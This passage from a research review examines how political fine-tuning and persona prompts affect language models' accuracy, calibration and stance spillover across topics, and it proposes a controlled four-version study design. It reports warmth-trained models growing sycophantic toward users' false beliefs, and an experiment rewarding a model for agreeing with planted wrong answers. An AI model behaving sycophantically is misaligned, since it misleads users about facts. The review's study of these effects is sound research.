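| Men | 85.63 | 86.20 | 86.93 | 83.69 |
| White people | 86.22 | 85.13 | 86.35 | 86.86 |

Both left-wing copies were better than both right-wing copies at detecting hate speech against Black people, Muslims, LGBTQ+ people, Asian people, Latino people and women. The right-wing copies did better when the targets were white people. Results for men were mixed, with the copy trained on right-wing news scoring best and the one trained on right-wing Reddit scoring worst, although Feng and colleagues write that right-wing copies tend to do better for both groups. Most of these gaps are only one or two points.

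On misinformation, the researchers found that left-wing copies were stricter with right-wing outlets and more lenient with left-wing ones, and that right-wing copies did the reverse. For example, the left-wing news copy scored between 82% and 90% on five left-leaning outlets, including CNN and the *New York Times*. It scored 93.10% on Fox, 92.86% on the *Washington Examiner*, 91.30% on Breitbart, 82.35% on the *Washington Times* and 96.30% on the *National Review*, all right-leaning outlets.

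The scores for single outlets are probably very noisy. All five right-wing scores match simple fractions, such as 14 out of 17 and 26 out of 27, so the test set may contain fewer than 30 items from each of these outlets. One different answer would then move a score by three to six points.

Two published examples show the pattern. Donald Trump claimed in 2016 that crime was reaching record levels, and Bernie Sanders claimed that people in Flint, Michigan, were paying three times as much for poisoned water as he paid for clean water in Vermont. The dataset labels both claims as false, and the original RoBERTa classified them the same way. Both right-wing copies classified Trump's claim as true and Sanders's as false, while both left-wing copies did the opposite. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how common such mistakes were, but they match the persona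 explanation's prediction that each copy would repeat its own camp's errors and detect the other's.

Because the partisan copies made partly different mistakes, an ensemble of them scored 90.88 on misinformation detection, about two points above the original RoBERTa. Combining models often raises accuracy anyway, so political diversity may account for only part of the gain.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to current chatbots. RoBERTa is a small model, and the experiment measured how it labelled other people's claims after training on thousands of labelled examples, which is different from measuring whether a chatbot's own statements are true.

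### Llama and Mistral on logic questions

Korver and colleagues tested nine chat models. They left seven unchanged and told them to act as a left-wing or right-wing person: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi-4, Gemma 3 27B, Grok 2 and GPT-4.1. The other two were versions of Llama and Mistral fine-tuned with PoliTune's data and DPO method, with a left-wing and a right-wing copy of each.

To see whether fine-tuning had damaged reasoning, they used two MMLU subjects, formal logic and logical fallacies.

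| Model | Left-wing copy | Base model | Right-wing copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51.2% | 61.1% | 60.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.0% | 50.6% | 26.6% |

They conclude that political fine-tuning comes at the expense of general reasoning. The numbers support this less clearly than it first appears. The paper doesn't give the number of questions, but MMLU has roughly 290 in these two subjects. Each score therefore has a sampling error of about 3 points, and the difference between two scores has an error of about 4. (The second figure is probably a little too high, because all copies presumably answered the same questions.)

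The right-wing copy of Llama lost 0.2 points, or about half a question, which is effectively no loss. The left-wing copy of Llama lost 9.9 points, which is probably not due to chance. The left-wing copy of Mistral lost 5.6 points, which could be chance, while the right-wing copy lost 24 points, by far the largest loss. So left-wing training did more damage to Llama, and right-wing training did more damage to Mistral. Each copy has only one score, so there is no way to tell how much the results would vary if someone repeated the training.

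The right-wing copy of Mistral scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, but the cause of this collapse is unclear. The copy may have lost the ability to reason logically. But a model would get a similar score if it always chose the same letter, or if it replied with an opinion that the marking program couldn't match to an option. Korver and colleagues don't report how often each letter came up or how many replies were invalid. Asking the copy to explain its answers, or comparing the probabilities it gave to the four letters, could have distinguished a loss of reasoning ability from a problem with how it gave its answers.

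The copy's political scores are also inconclusive. Random answers to the Political Compass score near the centre, and the base models started slightly to the left, so a model whose answers no longer depended on the options would also appear to move right.

Korver and colleagues suspect the training data, because nobody had checked the social media posts for accuracy. This is plausible, but the posts influenced the models only indirectly. If the researchers followed PoliTune's DPO procedure, their models learned from answers that Llama 3 70B had written using the posts as a starting point. Falsehoods could have entered through the questions or through claims that Llama repeated or invented, and nobody seems to have checked those either. It is also unclear why a false statement about immigration, for example, would make a model worse at formal logic. It seems at least as likely that the training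 itself damaged the models more generally.

The study has no control model trained on the same number of non-political answer pairs, which would help to decide between these explanations. Large losses are not inevitable, since Graham and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's GSM8K score stayed within a point of its original value after slanted economics training.

### Political questions from TruthfulQA

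To test factual accuracy, Korver and colleagues used two sets of questions from TruthfulQA. The first has 90 "politically sensitive" questions on subjects such as stereotypes, conspiracies and religion, including one about the country where Barack Obama was born. The second has 169 questions on general political knowledge, including law and economics. A small language model called BLEURT compared each answer with lists of acceptable and undesirable answers, and the answer counted as correct if it was closest in meaning to an acceptable one.

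Models role-playing a right-wing person did noticeably worse on the sensitive questions, especially those about religion and conspiracies. Fine-tuning tended to lower scores more than role-playing did, particularly for right-wing models, and the right-wing copy of Mistral dropped the most. Korver and colleagues report that the left-wing fine-tuned copies did better on sensitive questions, and they credit the training data with teaching them to handle sensitive subjects. They don't make clear whether these copies beat the base models or only the role-played versions. They published these results only as bar charts, without exact scores.

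With 90 questions, a score near 60% has a sampling error of about 5 points, and the difference between two such scores has an error of about 7 points. Modest gains and losses on the sensitive questions could therefore be due to chance. For the 169 knowledge questions, the errors are about 4 and 5 points.

The marking method could also favour one style over another. If a left-wing copy responds to a question about a stereotype by objecting to the question's premise, its reply may resemble an acceptable answer even if it contains little factual information. A right-wing copy might correctly reject a conspiracy theory but repeat enough of its wording to resemble the undesirable answer. People would need to read a sample of the replies to find out whether this happened.

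The choice of questions matters even more. The Obama question tests a falsehood that circulated mainly on the American right. If most of the 90 questions are like that, a right-wing copy will lose points and a left-wing copy will gain them, even if each has picked up as many of its own side's errors as the other. Lin and colleagues didn't set out to balance TruthfulQA's misconceptions between parties. A fair comparison would need as many falsehoods popular on the left as on the right, with a separate score for each group.

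Korver and colleagues also report that models with stronger political alignment tended to be less truthful. The correlation between a model's lean score and its accuracy on the sensitive questions was −0.55 for the lean that judge models assigned, −0.51 for the economic score on the Political Compass and −0.60 for the social score.

Lean scores are negative for the left and positive for the right in the judges' instructions and the chart labels, but one sentence in the paper reverses the signs. On the scale used in the instructions and charts, a negative correlation means that accuracy was lower in models further to the right, so it doesn't measure the effect of being more partisan in either direction.

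In a hypothetical example, three models have leans of −8 (left-wing), 0 and +8 (right-wing), and they answer 75%, 65% and 55% of questions correctly. The correlation between lean and accuracy is −1, the strongest possible. But if strength of partisanship is measured as distance from zero, the values are 8, 0 and 8, and the correlation with accuracy is zero, because the left-wing model scores as far above the neutral model as the right-wing model scores below it.

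Korver and colleagues come close to this reading elsewhere in the paper, where they suggest that right-leaning alignment may reduce agreement with the norms built into truthfulness benchmarks. To test whether partisanship itself reduces accuracy, they would have to compare accuracy with each copy's distance from its base model, regardless of direction. They used absolute values for their measures of anger and toxicity, but apparently not for lean.

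On the knowledge questions, the correlations with lean were close to zero, between −0.15 and 0.03. Models further to the right did consistently worse only on the subjects where political camps are most likely to hold different beliefs, not on law and economics. This pattern fits the persona explanation better than a general loss of knowledge, though a lopsided set of sensitive questions could also produce it.

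### Role-played partisans judging evidence

Models role-playing as right-wing lost accuracy on sensitive questions even though role-play changes no weights, so a model can become less accurate on such a test without forgetting anything. Fine-tuning may have lowered scores further because it did additional damage, or because it produced a stronger persona. A stronger persona is a realistic explanation, since Korver and colleagues found that role-played models stayed closer to the left-leaning starting point than fine-tuned ones did.

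Role-play can also exaggerate the hostility that training produces. When left-wing versions of Llama completed sentences about famous politicians, judges rated the text about conservatives as angrier than the text about liberals. On a ten-point scale, the gap was 4.20 for the role-played version and 2.74 for the fine-tuned one.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* tested seven open models with 200,000 invented personas and found broader and more polarised shifts in the larger ones. Korver and colleagues saw the biggest moves to the right in their three largest models, Gemma 3, Grok 2 and GPT-4.1. But they found that larger models tended to be more truthful, so a model that imitates a partisan more convincingly isn't necessarily worse at factual questions.

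Other studies have asked models role-playing as partisans to judge content written by others. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) gave six models a large set of personas, used the Political Compass to find the most extreme ones, and had those personas classify harmful content. The test material included 10,000 statements sampled from the Hate-Identity dataset that Feng and colleagues had used.

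The results were similar to those for RoBERTa, even though the models were newer and had not been retrained. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but personas from different camps differed in how readily they called something harmful. In larger models, personas agreed more with others from their own camp and less with those from the other. On a more political task, the personas tended to defend their own perspective and play down harm involving the opposing one.

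The effects of personas in general can be small. Civelli and colleagues cite two studies that found this. In a test by Zheng and colleagues, 162 roles did not improve performance on factual tasks, and in one by Hu and Collier, personas often explained less than 10% of the variation in subjective labels. The effects could still be larger on the narrow set of claims that divide political camps.

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to process evidence in a way that leads to a desired conclusion. Pate and colleagues found no human-like pattern of motivated reasoning in models without personas. They compared average responses across the conditions of each human study. In one study, some participants learned that they would later have to justify their party loyalty, which pushed their opinions towards their party's position. Where the models gave enough usable replies, their average correlation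 with the human results ranged from −0.08 to 0.42, and none of the individual correlations was strongly positive. Some models declined to answer so often that the researchers dropped them from a comparison.

Pate and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Dash and colleagues and by Cho and colleagues, in which assigned personas did bias models in ways that resemble motivated reasoning. Together, the studies suggest that chat models reason in partisan ways when given a persona, but not in general. Models fine-tuned to be partisan could behave the same way. Researchers could test this by showing a partisan copy and its base model two equally strong pieces of evidence, one for the copy's side and one against it, and comparing how each model rates them. None of the experiments in the table at the start of this section made this comparison.

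He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models*, came closest to testing role-played partisans in realistic use. They gave GPT-5.1 left-wing or right-wing instructions and let it search only news outlets from the matching side, such as the *Guardian* and *Mother Jones* for the left and Fox News and Breitbart for the right. They also told it to begin with a verdict, give at least three sources and include fact-checking services such as Snopes where possible. These instructions may have limited the effect of the slant. Because each version had both a partisan persona and partisan sources, the experiment can't show which of the two caused any particular mistake.

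Across the two experiments, 705 people rated how much they trusted each headline before and after talking to a bot. Their trust generally moved towards the bot's verdict, even when its politics differed from theirs. Their trust also changed significantly when the bot was wrong or couldn't reach a conclusion.

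## What non-political fine-tuning shows about losses and calibration

Korver and colleagues had no control model, but some researchers who train chatbots to be friendly have used one. Their work is a useful comparison because a trainer can make an answer warmer or more partisan without changing its factual claims.

### Warm models and their errors

In July 2025, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, reported that five models trained to be warm made 10 to 30 percentage points more errors than the originals. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) published a revised version in *Nature* the following April, with a more cautious title: *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. (Sycophancy is agreeing with users even when they are wrong.)

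The researchers started with 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the answers in a warmer style without changing the meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned the five models on the rewritten conversations and tested them on general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medical exam questions (MedQA) and requests for disinformation (from the MASK benchmark).

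The abstract of the *Nature* version still gives an increase in errors of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase was 7.4 points. The increase was 8.6 points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on the disinformation requests and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and to 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion. A test of partisan models should include questions in which the user asserts a political falsehood, because plain questions alone may lead to an underestimate of the errors.

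Scores on MMLU and GSM8K barely changed, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A study that used only these two benchmarks would have missed most of the damage.

To test whether any fine-tuning would have the same effect, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained models on "cold" versions of the answers, which were direct, concise and unemotional. The preprint did this for two models, and the *Nature* version added GPT-4o. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above those of the original models to 13 points below. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and 79% of these differences were statistically significant. The researchers concluded that warmth probably caused the losses, though they note that the warm and cold answers may also differ in other ways.

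### The same conversations without the warm tone

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, used a different control. They made three versions of the training data from 15,870 conversations in the same public collection. The "no-tone" version kept ChatGPT's original answers, the warm version used rewrites based on Ibrahim and colleagues' instructions, and the "adaptive" version varied the tone with the type of question. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version, with identical settings.

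The next table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on three tests, in percentage points. The last column is the warm change minus the no-tone change, which is the part the warm rewriting added.

| Test | Base model's score | Change after no-tone training | Change after warm training | Added by warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 39 | −14 | +2 | +16 |
| TruthfulQA | 74 | −9 | −9 | 0 |
| MASK | 50 | −16 | −8 | +8 |

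Warmth added no loss on any of the three. The warm model scored 9 points lower than the base model on TruthfulQA, but fine-tuning on ordinary answers from the same conversations lowered the score just as much. With only the base and warm models to compare, the fall would have looked like an effect of warmth.

The changes in Llama's GSM8K score after training may partly reflect how it set out its answers. The unchanged model's score rose from 39% to 65% when Shi and colleagues gave it a long prompt asking it to be warm, so it could evidently solve many more problems than its base score suggests. The MASK score here measures whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. It is based on only 125 items, so the 8-point difference could be due to chance.

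The same subtraction gives more mixed results across the other tests and models. Negative numbers mean the warm copy did worse than the no-tone copy.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | +16 | −4 | +4 |
| LogiQA (logic) | −3 | +1 | +7 |
| HumanEval (coding) | +3 | 0 | +5 |
| TruthfulQA | 0 | +3 | +1 |
| MASK (honesty) | +8 | +2 | +15 |
| TriviaQA | −4 | −4 | +9 |
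| BeaverTails (safe responses) | −5 | +2 | −3 |
| MedQA | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Medical-o1 (medical reasoning) | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The largest losses from warmth were 5 points on safe responses for Llama, 4 points on GSM8K for Qwen3, and 4 points on TriviaQA for both. The TriviaQA losses are close to the 4.9 points that Ibrahim and colleagues found, but with 500 questions the difference between two scores has a sampling error of about 3 points. DeepSeek's warm copy beat its no-tone copy on seven of the nine tests, mainly because no-tone training had badly hurt that model, lowering its score by 27 points on GSM8K and 26 on MASK.

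### Why the two controls disagree

In one study, training without warmth did little harm, while in the other it often did as much harm as training with warmth. Differences between the models may partly explain this. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control on GPT-4o and on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, all much larger than the models Shi and colleagues used. No model received both controls.

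The training answers also came from different sources. The no-tone answers came from early versions of ChatGPT, and a newer model may get worse by imitating them. The warm and cold answers were rewritten by a language model, which may also have tidied or corrected them. The difference between the warm and no-tone results therefore reflects both warmth and rewriting. If the rewriting helped, it could hide a real loss from warmth. The cold control avoids this problem, but it changes the tone in the opposite direction, so it can't show how a neutral tone would have performed.

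In Shi and colleagues' data, the apparent effect of warmth on honesty depends on the control. All three warm copies scored higher on MASK than the no-tone copies, which suggests that warmth made the models more honest. But they scored lower than the adaptive copies, by 28 points for Llama, 3 for Qwen3 and 15 for DeepSeek, which suggests that warmth made them less honest.

Experiments with prompts provide separate evidence that warmth can reduce accuracy. When Shi and colleagues gave the unchanged Llama model the warm instructions, its TruthfulQA score fell from 74% to 58% and its medical reasoning score from 43% to 22%. As with role-play, forgetting can't be the cause. A prompt that asked for warmth only on emotional subjects raised the TruthfulQA score to 80%, which fits the persona explanation. The two studies suggest that fine-tuning and warmth can each do damage, and that their shares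 of it depend on the model and the test.

Losses were mostly smaller when the training data resembled the tests. Shi and colleagues built a second dataset of 4,803 examples, mostly from the training portions of benchmarks like those in their tests. After warm training on this data, Llama lost 1 point on GSM8K and none on TruthfulQA, and DeepSeek lost nothing on either. But honesty on MASK fell by 23 points for Llama, 13 for DeepSeek and 9 for Qwen3. The experiment lacked a no-tone control, so it's unclear how much of the fall came from warmth. Losses elsewhere may have been smaller because the models had trained on similar questions, or because this dataset was less than a third the size of the first.

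These results make the losses in partisan models harder to interpret. No-tone training left Llama's score on LogiQA, a logic test, unchanged, but lowered Qwen3's by 6 points and DeepSeek's by 8. Korver and colleagues' left-wing copies lost 9.9 and 5.6 points on logic questions from MMLU. The tests and training methods differed, but losses of roughly that size can evidently occur without political content. The 24-point fall in the right-wing copy of Mistral is harder to explain this way.

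### Neutral training also moves lean scores

The experiment by Kamal and colleagues shows that lean scores need a control model too. They trained each of their four models on eight datasets, one neutral and one political for each of four tasks. The neutral datasets contained film reviews, general conversations, mathematics problems and summaries of scientific papers. The political ones contained news articles labelled by political leaning, conversations with American voters, political question-and-answer sessions and summaries of political news.

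They then ran 2,693 Political Compass tests with varied prompts and settings. Each model had an economic and a social score for each of the four tasks, giving 32 comparisons with the base models for each type of training data. Neutral training significantly shifted the score in 26 of its 32 comparisons, and political training did so in 24.

Across 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task in the paper's tables (all except Mistral on question answering), the average size of the shift in economic score was 1.26 points after neutral training and 1.24 after political training. For the social score, it was 0.83 points after neutral training and 1.01 after political training. In one case, training Mistral to summarise scientific papers moved its economic score by 4.28 points, while training it to summarise political news moved it by 2.36.

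The data still made a difference. For the same model and task, the neutral and political copies moved by similar amounts but often to different positions, and they ended up an average of 1.45 points apart on the economic scale.

Small shifts in partisan experiments are therefore weak evidence that political content has changed a model's views. When Feng and colleagues continued pretraining models on partisan news, social scores moved by an average of 0.64 points, less than the average shift after neutral training here. The 7.38-point gap that Paschalides and colleagues created between progressive-left and centre models is much harder to attribute to fine-tuning alone, regardless of content. Both comparisons are rough because the studies used different models and prompts.

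### The design a partisan study needs

To measure the cost of a slant, researchers need four versions of the same model: the base model and three copies trained on neutral, left-wing and right-wing data. If A is a version's accuracy on a balanced set of checkable questions, the main quantities are:

Cost of slant = A(neutral) − [A(left) + A(right)] / 2

Left–right difference = A(left) − A(right)

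Suppose the base model scores 80%, the neutral copy 74%, the left-wing copy 73% and the right-wing copy 69%. Fine-tuning itself lowered the score by 6 points, the gap between the base model and the neutral copy. The left-wing and right-wing copies average 71%, so slant lowered the score by another 3 points on average, and the left–right difference is 4 points. Without the neutral copy, a study would have reported that right-wing training lowered the score by 11 points, when only 5 of them came from the slant.

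Both formulas are necessary because either one can be zero even when training has changed accuracy. If left-wing training raised accuracy by 4 points relative to the neutral copy and right-wing training lowered it by 4, the average accuracy loss from slant would be zero, but the left–right difference would be 8 points. If both lowered it by 4 points, the left–right difference would be zero and the average loss would be 4 points.

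The disagreement over warm models shows that the three datasets need to match closely. The best neutral data would probably pair the same political questions used in the partisan data with balanced answers from the same writer or model. At least one experiment on spillover includes such a control, with balanced answers about economics. The answers should also be similar in length, number of factual claims and rate of factual errors. If the partisan answers are blunt and the neutral ones full of qualifications, the comparison will partly measure the effect of bluntness. A second control, trained on non-political answers, could show whether discussing politics has any effect of its own.

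Researchers should train all three copies with the same method, number of steps and settings. This can be hard with commercial models. Ibrahim and colleagues had to use different learning rates for the warm and cold versions of GPT-4o because cold training was less stable. Researchers should repeat each training run several times, since a single unlucky run could look like an effect of ideology.

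The test also has to be fairly large. With 1,000 questions and accuracy near 75%, the standard error is about 1.7 points for the accuracy loss from slant and about 1.9 points for the left–right difference, so the 3-point loss in the example could be due to chance. Four times as many questions would halve these errors, and comparing the copies question by question would usually reduce them further.

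### Calibration after fine-tuning and preference training

No published study appears to have measured calibration after ideological fine-tuning. The evidence comes from other kinds of training, whose effect on calibration depends heavily on the method.

Turning a pretrained model into an assistant generally makes it less well calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models were significantly worse calibrated than models with only pretraining, in every conversation format tested. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that calibration can get worse even while accuracy improves. One reason is that most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, which gives developers an incentive to reward guessing. Most partisan experiments start from such an assistant, so the model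 may already be overconfident before the partisan fine-tuning begins.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared three ways of training Qwen3 4B on the same data: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to each question against one another. For multiple-choice questions, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

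The last column of the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random would give 50%.

| Version | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Right answer more confident than wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.2% | 16.3 points | 80.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 3.4 points | 87.9% |
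| GRPO | 80.6% | 13.5 points | 80.9% |
| DPO | 81.3% | 11.7 points | 78.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model much better calibrated. The paper's abstract states that GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence, but calibration error fell under both. Xie and colleagues attribute this fall to higher accuracy, which narrowed the gap between accuracy and a confidence level that was still too high. The clearest sign of harm is that the model became slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones after DPO. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows how further reinforcement learning affected an overconfident model.

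Xie and colleagues attribute the advantage of supervised fine-tuning to what each method rewards. Supervised fine-tuning pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training data. If 70% of the examples of a type of question have answer A, the best strategy is to give A a probability of 70%. GRPO and DPO reward the better answer without setting a target probability, so they can make the model nearly certain of an answer that is only slightly better.

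The benefit depends on training data that represents the questions fairly. In this experiment, the data covered the same seven tasks as the tests and included practice at judging whether answers were correct, while a partisan dataset normally does neither.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a one-sided political reward. Sahoo used GRPO to reward Qwen3 8B for agreeing with wrong answers planted in the prompt, with a bonus for confident language. A control model received supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 ordinary trivia questions. On 1,000 MMLU questions, calibration error was 9.7 points for the base model, 9.9 for the control and 10.3 for the sycophantic model.

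Despite the paper's title, these differences are well within chance, but they don't show that one-sided rewards are harmless. The model resisted the training, and in two of three sample conversations from before training, it corrected the planted answer. The MMLU test contained no planted answers, and it measured the probabilities the model assigned to four letters, not how confident its prose sounded. A model could have learned to sound certain when agreeing with a user without scoring worse on this test.

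Whether a fine-tuned model appears overconfident or underconfident can depend on how researchers measure confidence. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) finds that after supervised fine-tuning, measures based on the probability of the model's words tended towards overconfidence, while those based on the consistency of its answers tended towards underconfidence. A study of partisan models should therefore use more than one measure.

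### How one-sided answers could worsen calibration

Partisan training data could cause overconfidence even if it contains no false statements. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about the effects of policies that one political side supports. It gets 70 right and reports 70% confidence in each answer, so it is perfectly calibrated. The trainer then fine-tunes it on assertive answers that never mention contrary evidence. If the model still gets the same 70 questions right but now reports 95% confidence, its calibration error has risen from 0 to 25 percentage points, which a study that measured only accuracy would miss.

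If experts disagree about a claim but every answer in the supervised fine-tuning data endorses it, the model learns to endorse it almost every time. The probability the model gives the claim then reflects how often the training answers endorsed it, not how likely it is to be true.

Preference training could have a stronger effect. Under the usual formula for preferences, the score gap that fits the labellers' choices is

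gap = ln( p / (1 − p) )

where p is the share of labellers who prefer the favoured answer. The gap is 2.9 points if they prefer it 95% of the time and 4.6 points at 99%. If they always choose their own side's answer, no finite gap is large enough, and each further round of training can push the model closer to certainty. In practice, the penalty for drifting from the starting model and the limited number of training steps restrain this. A dataset in which the favoured side sometimes loses because its answer is factually wrong would also provide a natural limit.

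Assistants can be overconfident about politics without any partisan training. *Polistemics* (2026) tested general-purpose models on political and election information in Germany and the Netherlands. The models often answered confidently without mentioning that the evidence was vague or contradictory. Differences between parties varied by model and were specific to particular parties rather than broadly ideological. They shrank when the researchers hid the party names, which suggests that the models relied partly on their existing associations with each party. Partisan training could strengthen those associations, but nobody seems to have tested this.

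Researchers could do so by adding confidence measurements to the four-version design, but a single calibration score might hide the effect. Suppose a partisan model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence. It gets 30 of 50 right on claims that help its side and all 50 right on claims that hurt it. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so its calibration error appears to be zero. Separate scores for the two groups would show that it is 20 points overconfident about claims that help its side and 20 points underconfident about those that hurt it.

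## Whether a stance trained on one issue spreads to others

A developer who fine-tunes a model on tax policy and tests it only on tax policy would miss any changes in its answers on crime, medicine or history, including new factual errors. The persona explanation predicts such spillover, because a model that learns a partisan's voice from answers about taxes should use it on other subjects too.

### Trained on one topic, tested on six

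Chen, He and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of whether a stance trained on one issue spreads to others, in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* They built a dataset, IdeoINST, of about 6,000 questions on six topics: crime and guns, the economy and inequality, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. They started from Pew survey questions and had GPT-4 write more like them. GPT-4 then wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each question, each in under 100 words and without stating its political leaning.

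The researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B on answers from one side about one topic, using roughly 1,000 examples per copy. They first removed any training question that also touched on one of the other five topics. They then tested every copy on all six, with GPT-4 labelling each answer as left, neutral or right. The lean score is

S = share of right-leaning answers − share of left-leaning answers

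so it runs from −1 (every answer leans left) to +1 (every answer leans right). Before training, 56.5% of GPT-3.5's answers on science leaned left and 4.8% leaned right, which gives a score of −0.52. The shift is the score after training minus the score before, and it can be as large as 2 in either direction.

The table shows results for one copy of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned only on right-leaning answers about race. The last column gives the score of the right-leaning answers that GPT-4 wrote for each topic, as a guide to how high a thoroughly right-leaning model might score. All figures come from the published label shares, with shifts calculated before rounding.

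| Topic tested | Before training | After training on race | Shift | GPT-4's right-leaning answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and guns | −0.11 | +0.83 | +0.94 | +0.86 |
| Economy and inequality | −0.78 | +0.84 | +1.62 | +0.88 |
| Gender and sexuality | −0.85 | +0.45 | +1.30 | +0.35 |
| Immigration | −0.29 | +0.78 | +1.07 | +0.87 |
| Race | −0.82 | +0.69 | +1.51 | +0.50 |
| Science | −0.52 | +0.35 | +0.86 | +0.34 |

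By this measure, the stance spread almost completely. On every topic, the copy's answers scored either within 0.1 of answers written to be right-leaning on that topic or further right than them. The science score looks modest mainly because GPT-4 labelled most of its own right-leaning science answers as neutral.

Training on left-leaning answers about race moved GPT-3.5 much less, by 0.10 on science and 0.69 on guns, partly because it already leaned left on most topics. Llama's spillover was weaker and less consistent. Right-leaning answers about race moved its science score by only 0.16, and right-leaning answers about immigration moved its guns score to the left, from −0.06 to −0.25. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to manipulate, but the two models differed in more than size, since GPT-3.5 was trained through OpenAI's service and Llama on the researchers' own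 machines.

The shifts may also look larger in testing than they would to a user. The researchers' published prompt for collecting answers instructs the model to reflect "a distinct political ideology", which can be right, left or neutral. This encourages a model that would normally avoid taking sides to pick one, so fine-tuning may have changed which side it picked more than how often it would offer an opinion unasked.

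Some of the spillover could also come from principles stated outright in the training answers. One right-leaning answer about affirmative action praises merit and individual capability, and a model that applies those values consistently will also give right-leaning answers about inequality, without having to infer what kind of person is speaking. This explains the shift on science less naturally.

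Imitation of phrases that GPT-4 recognises as partisan is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Chen and colleagues gave the copies the Political Compass Test and scored the results with the questionnaire's own formula, which depends on agreement and disagreement, not phrasing. Left-trained copies moved towards the libertarian left and right-trained copies towards the authoritarian right, whichever topic they had learned from. The researchers also had Claude 3 Sonnet label the answers, because it agreed with GPT-4 less often than their other alternative judge did. By its labels, every right-trained copy of GPT-3.5 moved right, by 0.63 to 0.89, and every left-trained copy moved left, by 0.35 to 0.65.

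A small amount of slanted data on one issue was often enough to shift a model's stance on others. After training on 100 left-leaning answers about gender, Llama's score on immigration fell from near zero to about −0.7. The same number of right-leaning answers moved the model clearly to the right on race and the economy but had almost no effect on immigration. When the researchers mixed 1,000 slanted answers about gender into 52,000 general training examples, scores on other topics still shifted substantially. The slanted answers made up only about 2% of that data, but the result doesn't show that a few dozen would have the same effect in a dataset of that size.

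Later work found cross-topic effects in other models. For example, *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports them in four models and links them to particular neurons.

### From economics to criminal justice and music

Chen and colleagues compared left-trained and right-trained copies but had no copy trained on balanced answers. Graham and colleagues included one. They wrote 200 economics questions and gave each a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer, all in dry academic prose. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers. On the best tax base, for example, the right-leaning answer favours taxing consumption because taxes on capital discourage investment. The left-leaning answer favours taxing capital and wealth, and the balanced one weighs efficiency, fairness and administrative cost.

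The researchers describe the answers as factually defensible, a looser standard than accurate. The right-leaning answer states that the compliance costs of taxing all income exceed any theoretical gain in efficiency, and the left-leaning one states that the welfare gains from progressive taxation outweigh its efficiency costs. Economists dispute both claims, so the data contains one-sided factual claims as well as values.

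To measure spillover, they asked each copy about topics absent from its training and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For a question p in category k, the shift is

Δₖ(p) = s̄ₖ(p, fine-tuned model) − s̄ₖ(p, base model)

where s̄ is the average score over repeated answers to the same question. Averaging Δ over all the questions in a category gives the category's shift. A negative number means a move to the right, the opposite of Chen and colleagues' convention. Graham and colleagues call the range of categories with a statistically significant shift the "breadth" of the effect.

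| Category | Right-trained | Left-trained | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment and nature | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Non-Western politics | −0.23 | +0.20 | −0.04 |
| Education | −0.21 | +0.19 | −0.06 |
| History before 1900 | −0.20 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Personal relationships | −0.19 | +0.15 | −0.03 |
| Science and technology | −0.18 | +0.21 | −0.04 |
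| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Moral questions | −0.15 | +0.16 | −0.03 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |

The right-trained copy moved right in all ten categories, by an average of 0.20, and the left-trained copy moved left in all ten, by an average of 0.19. The effect extended to everyday matters such as holidays and food, but answers about hobbies and games, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed.

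The balanced copy also moved right, by an average of 0.05. Graham and colleagues suggest that even balanced economics has right-wing implications compared with GPT-4.1's usual answers. The copy may instead have moved towards the centre, since its average score on new economics questions was 0.50, the midpoint of the scale, while the base model's was 0.54. Compared with the balanced copy, the right-trained copy moved 0.15 to the right and the left-trained copy 0.25 to the left, so the two effects are less equal than they appear against the base model.

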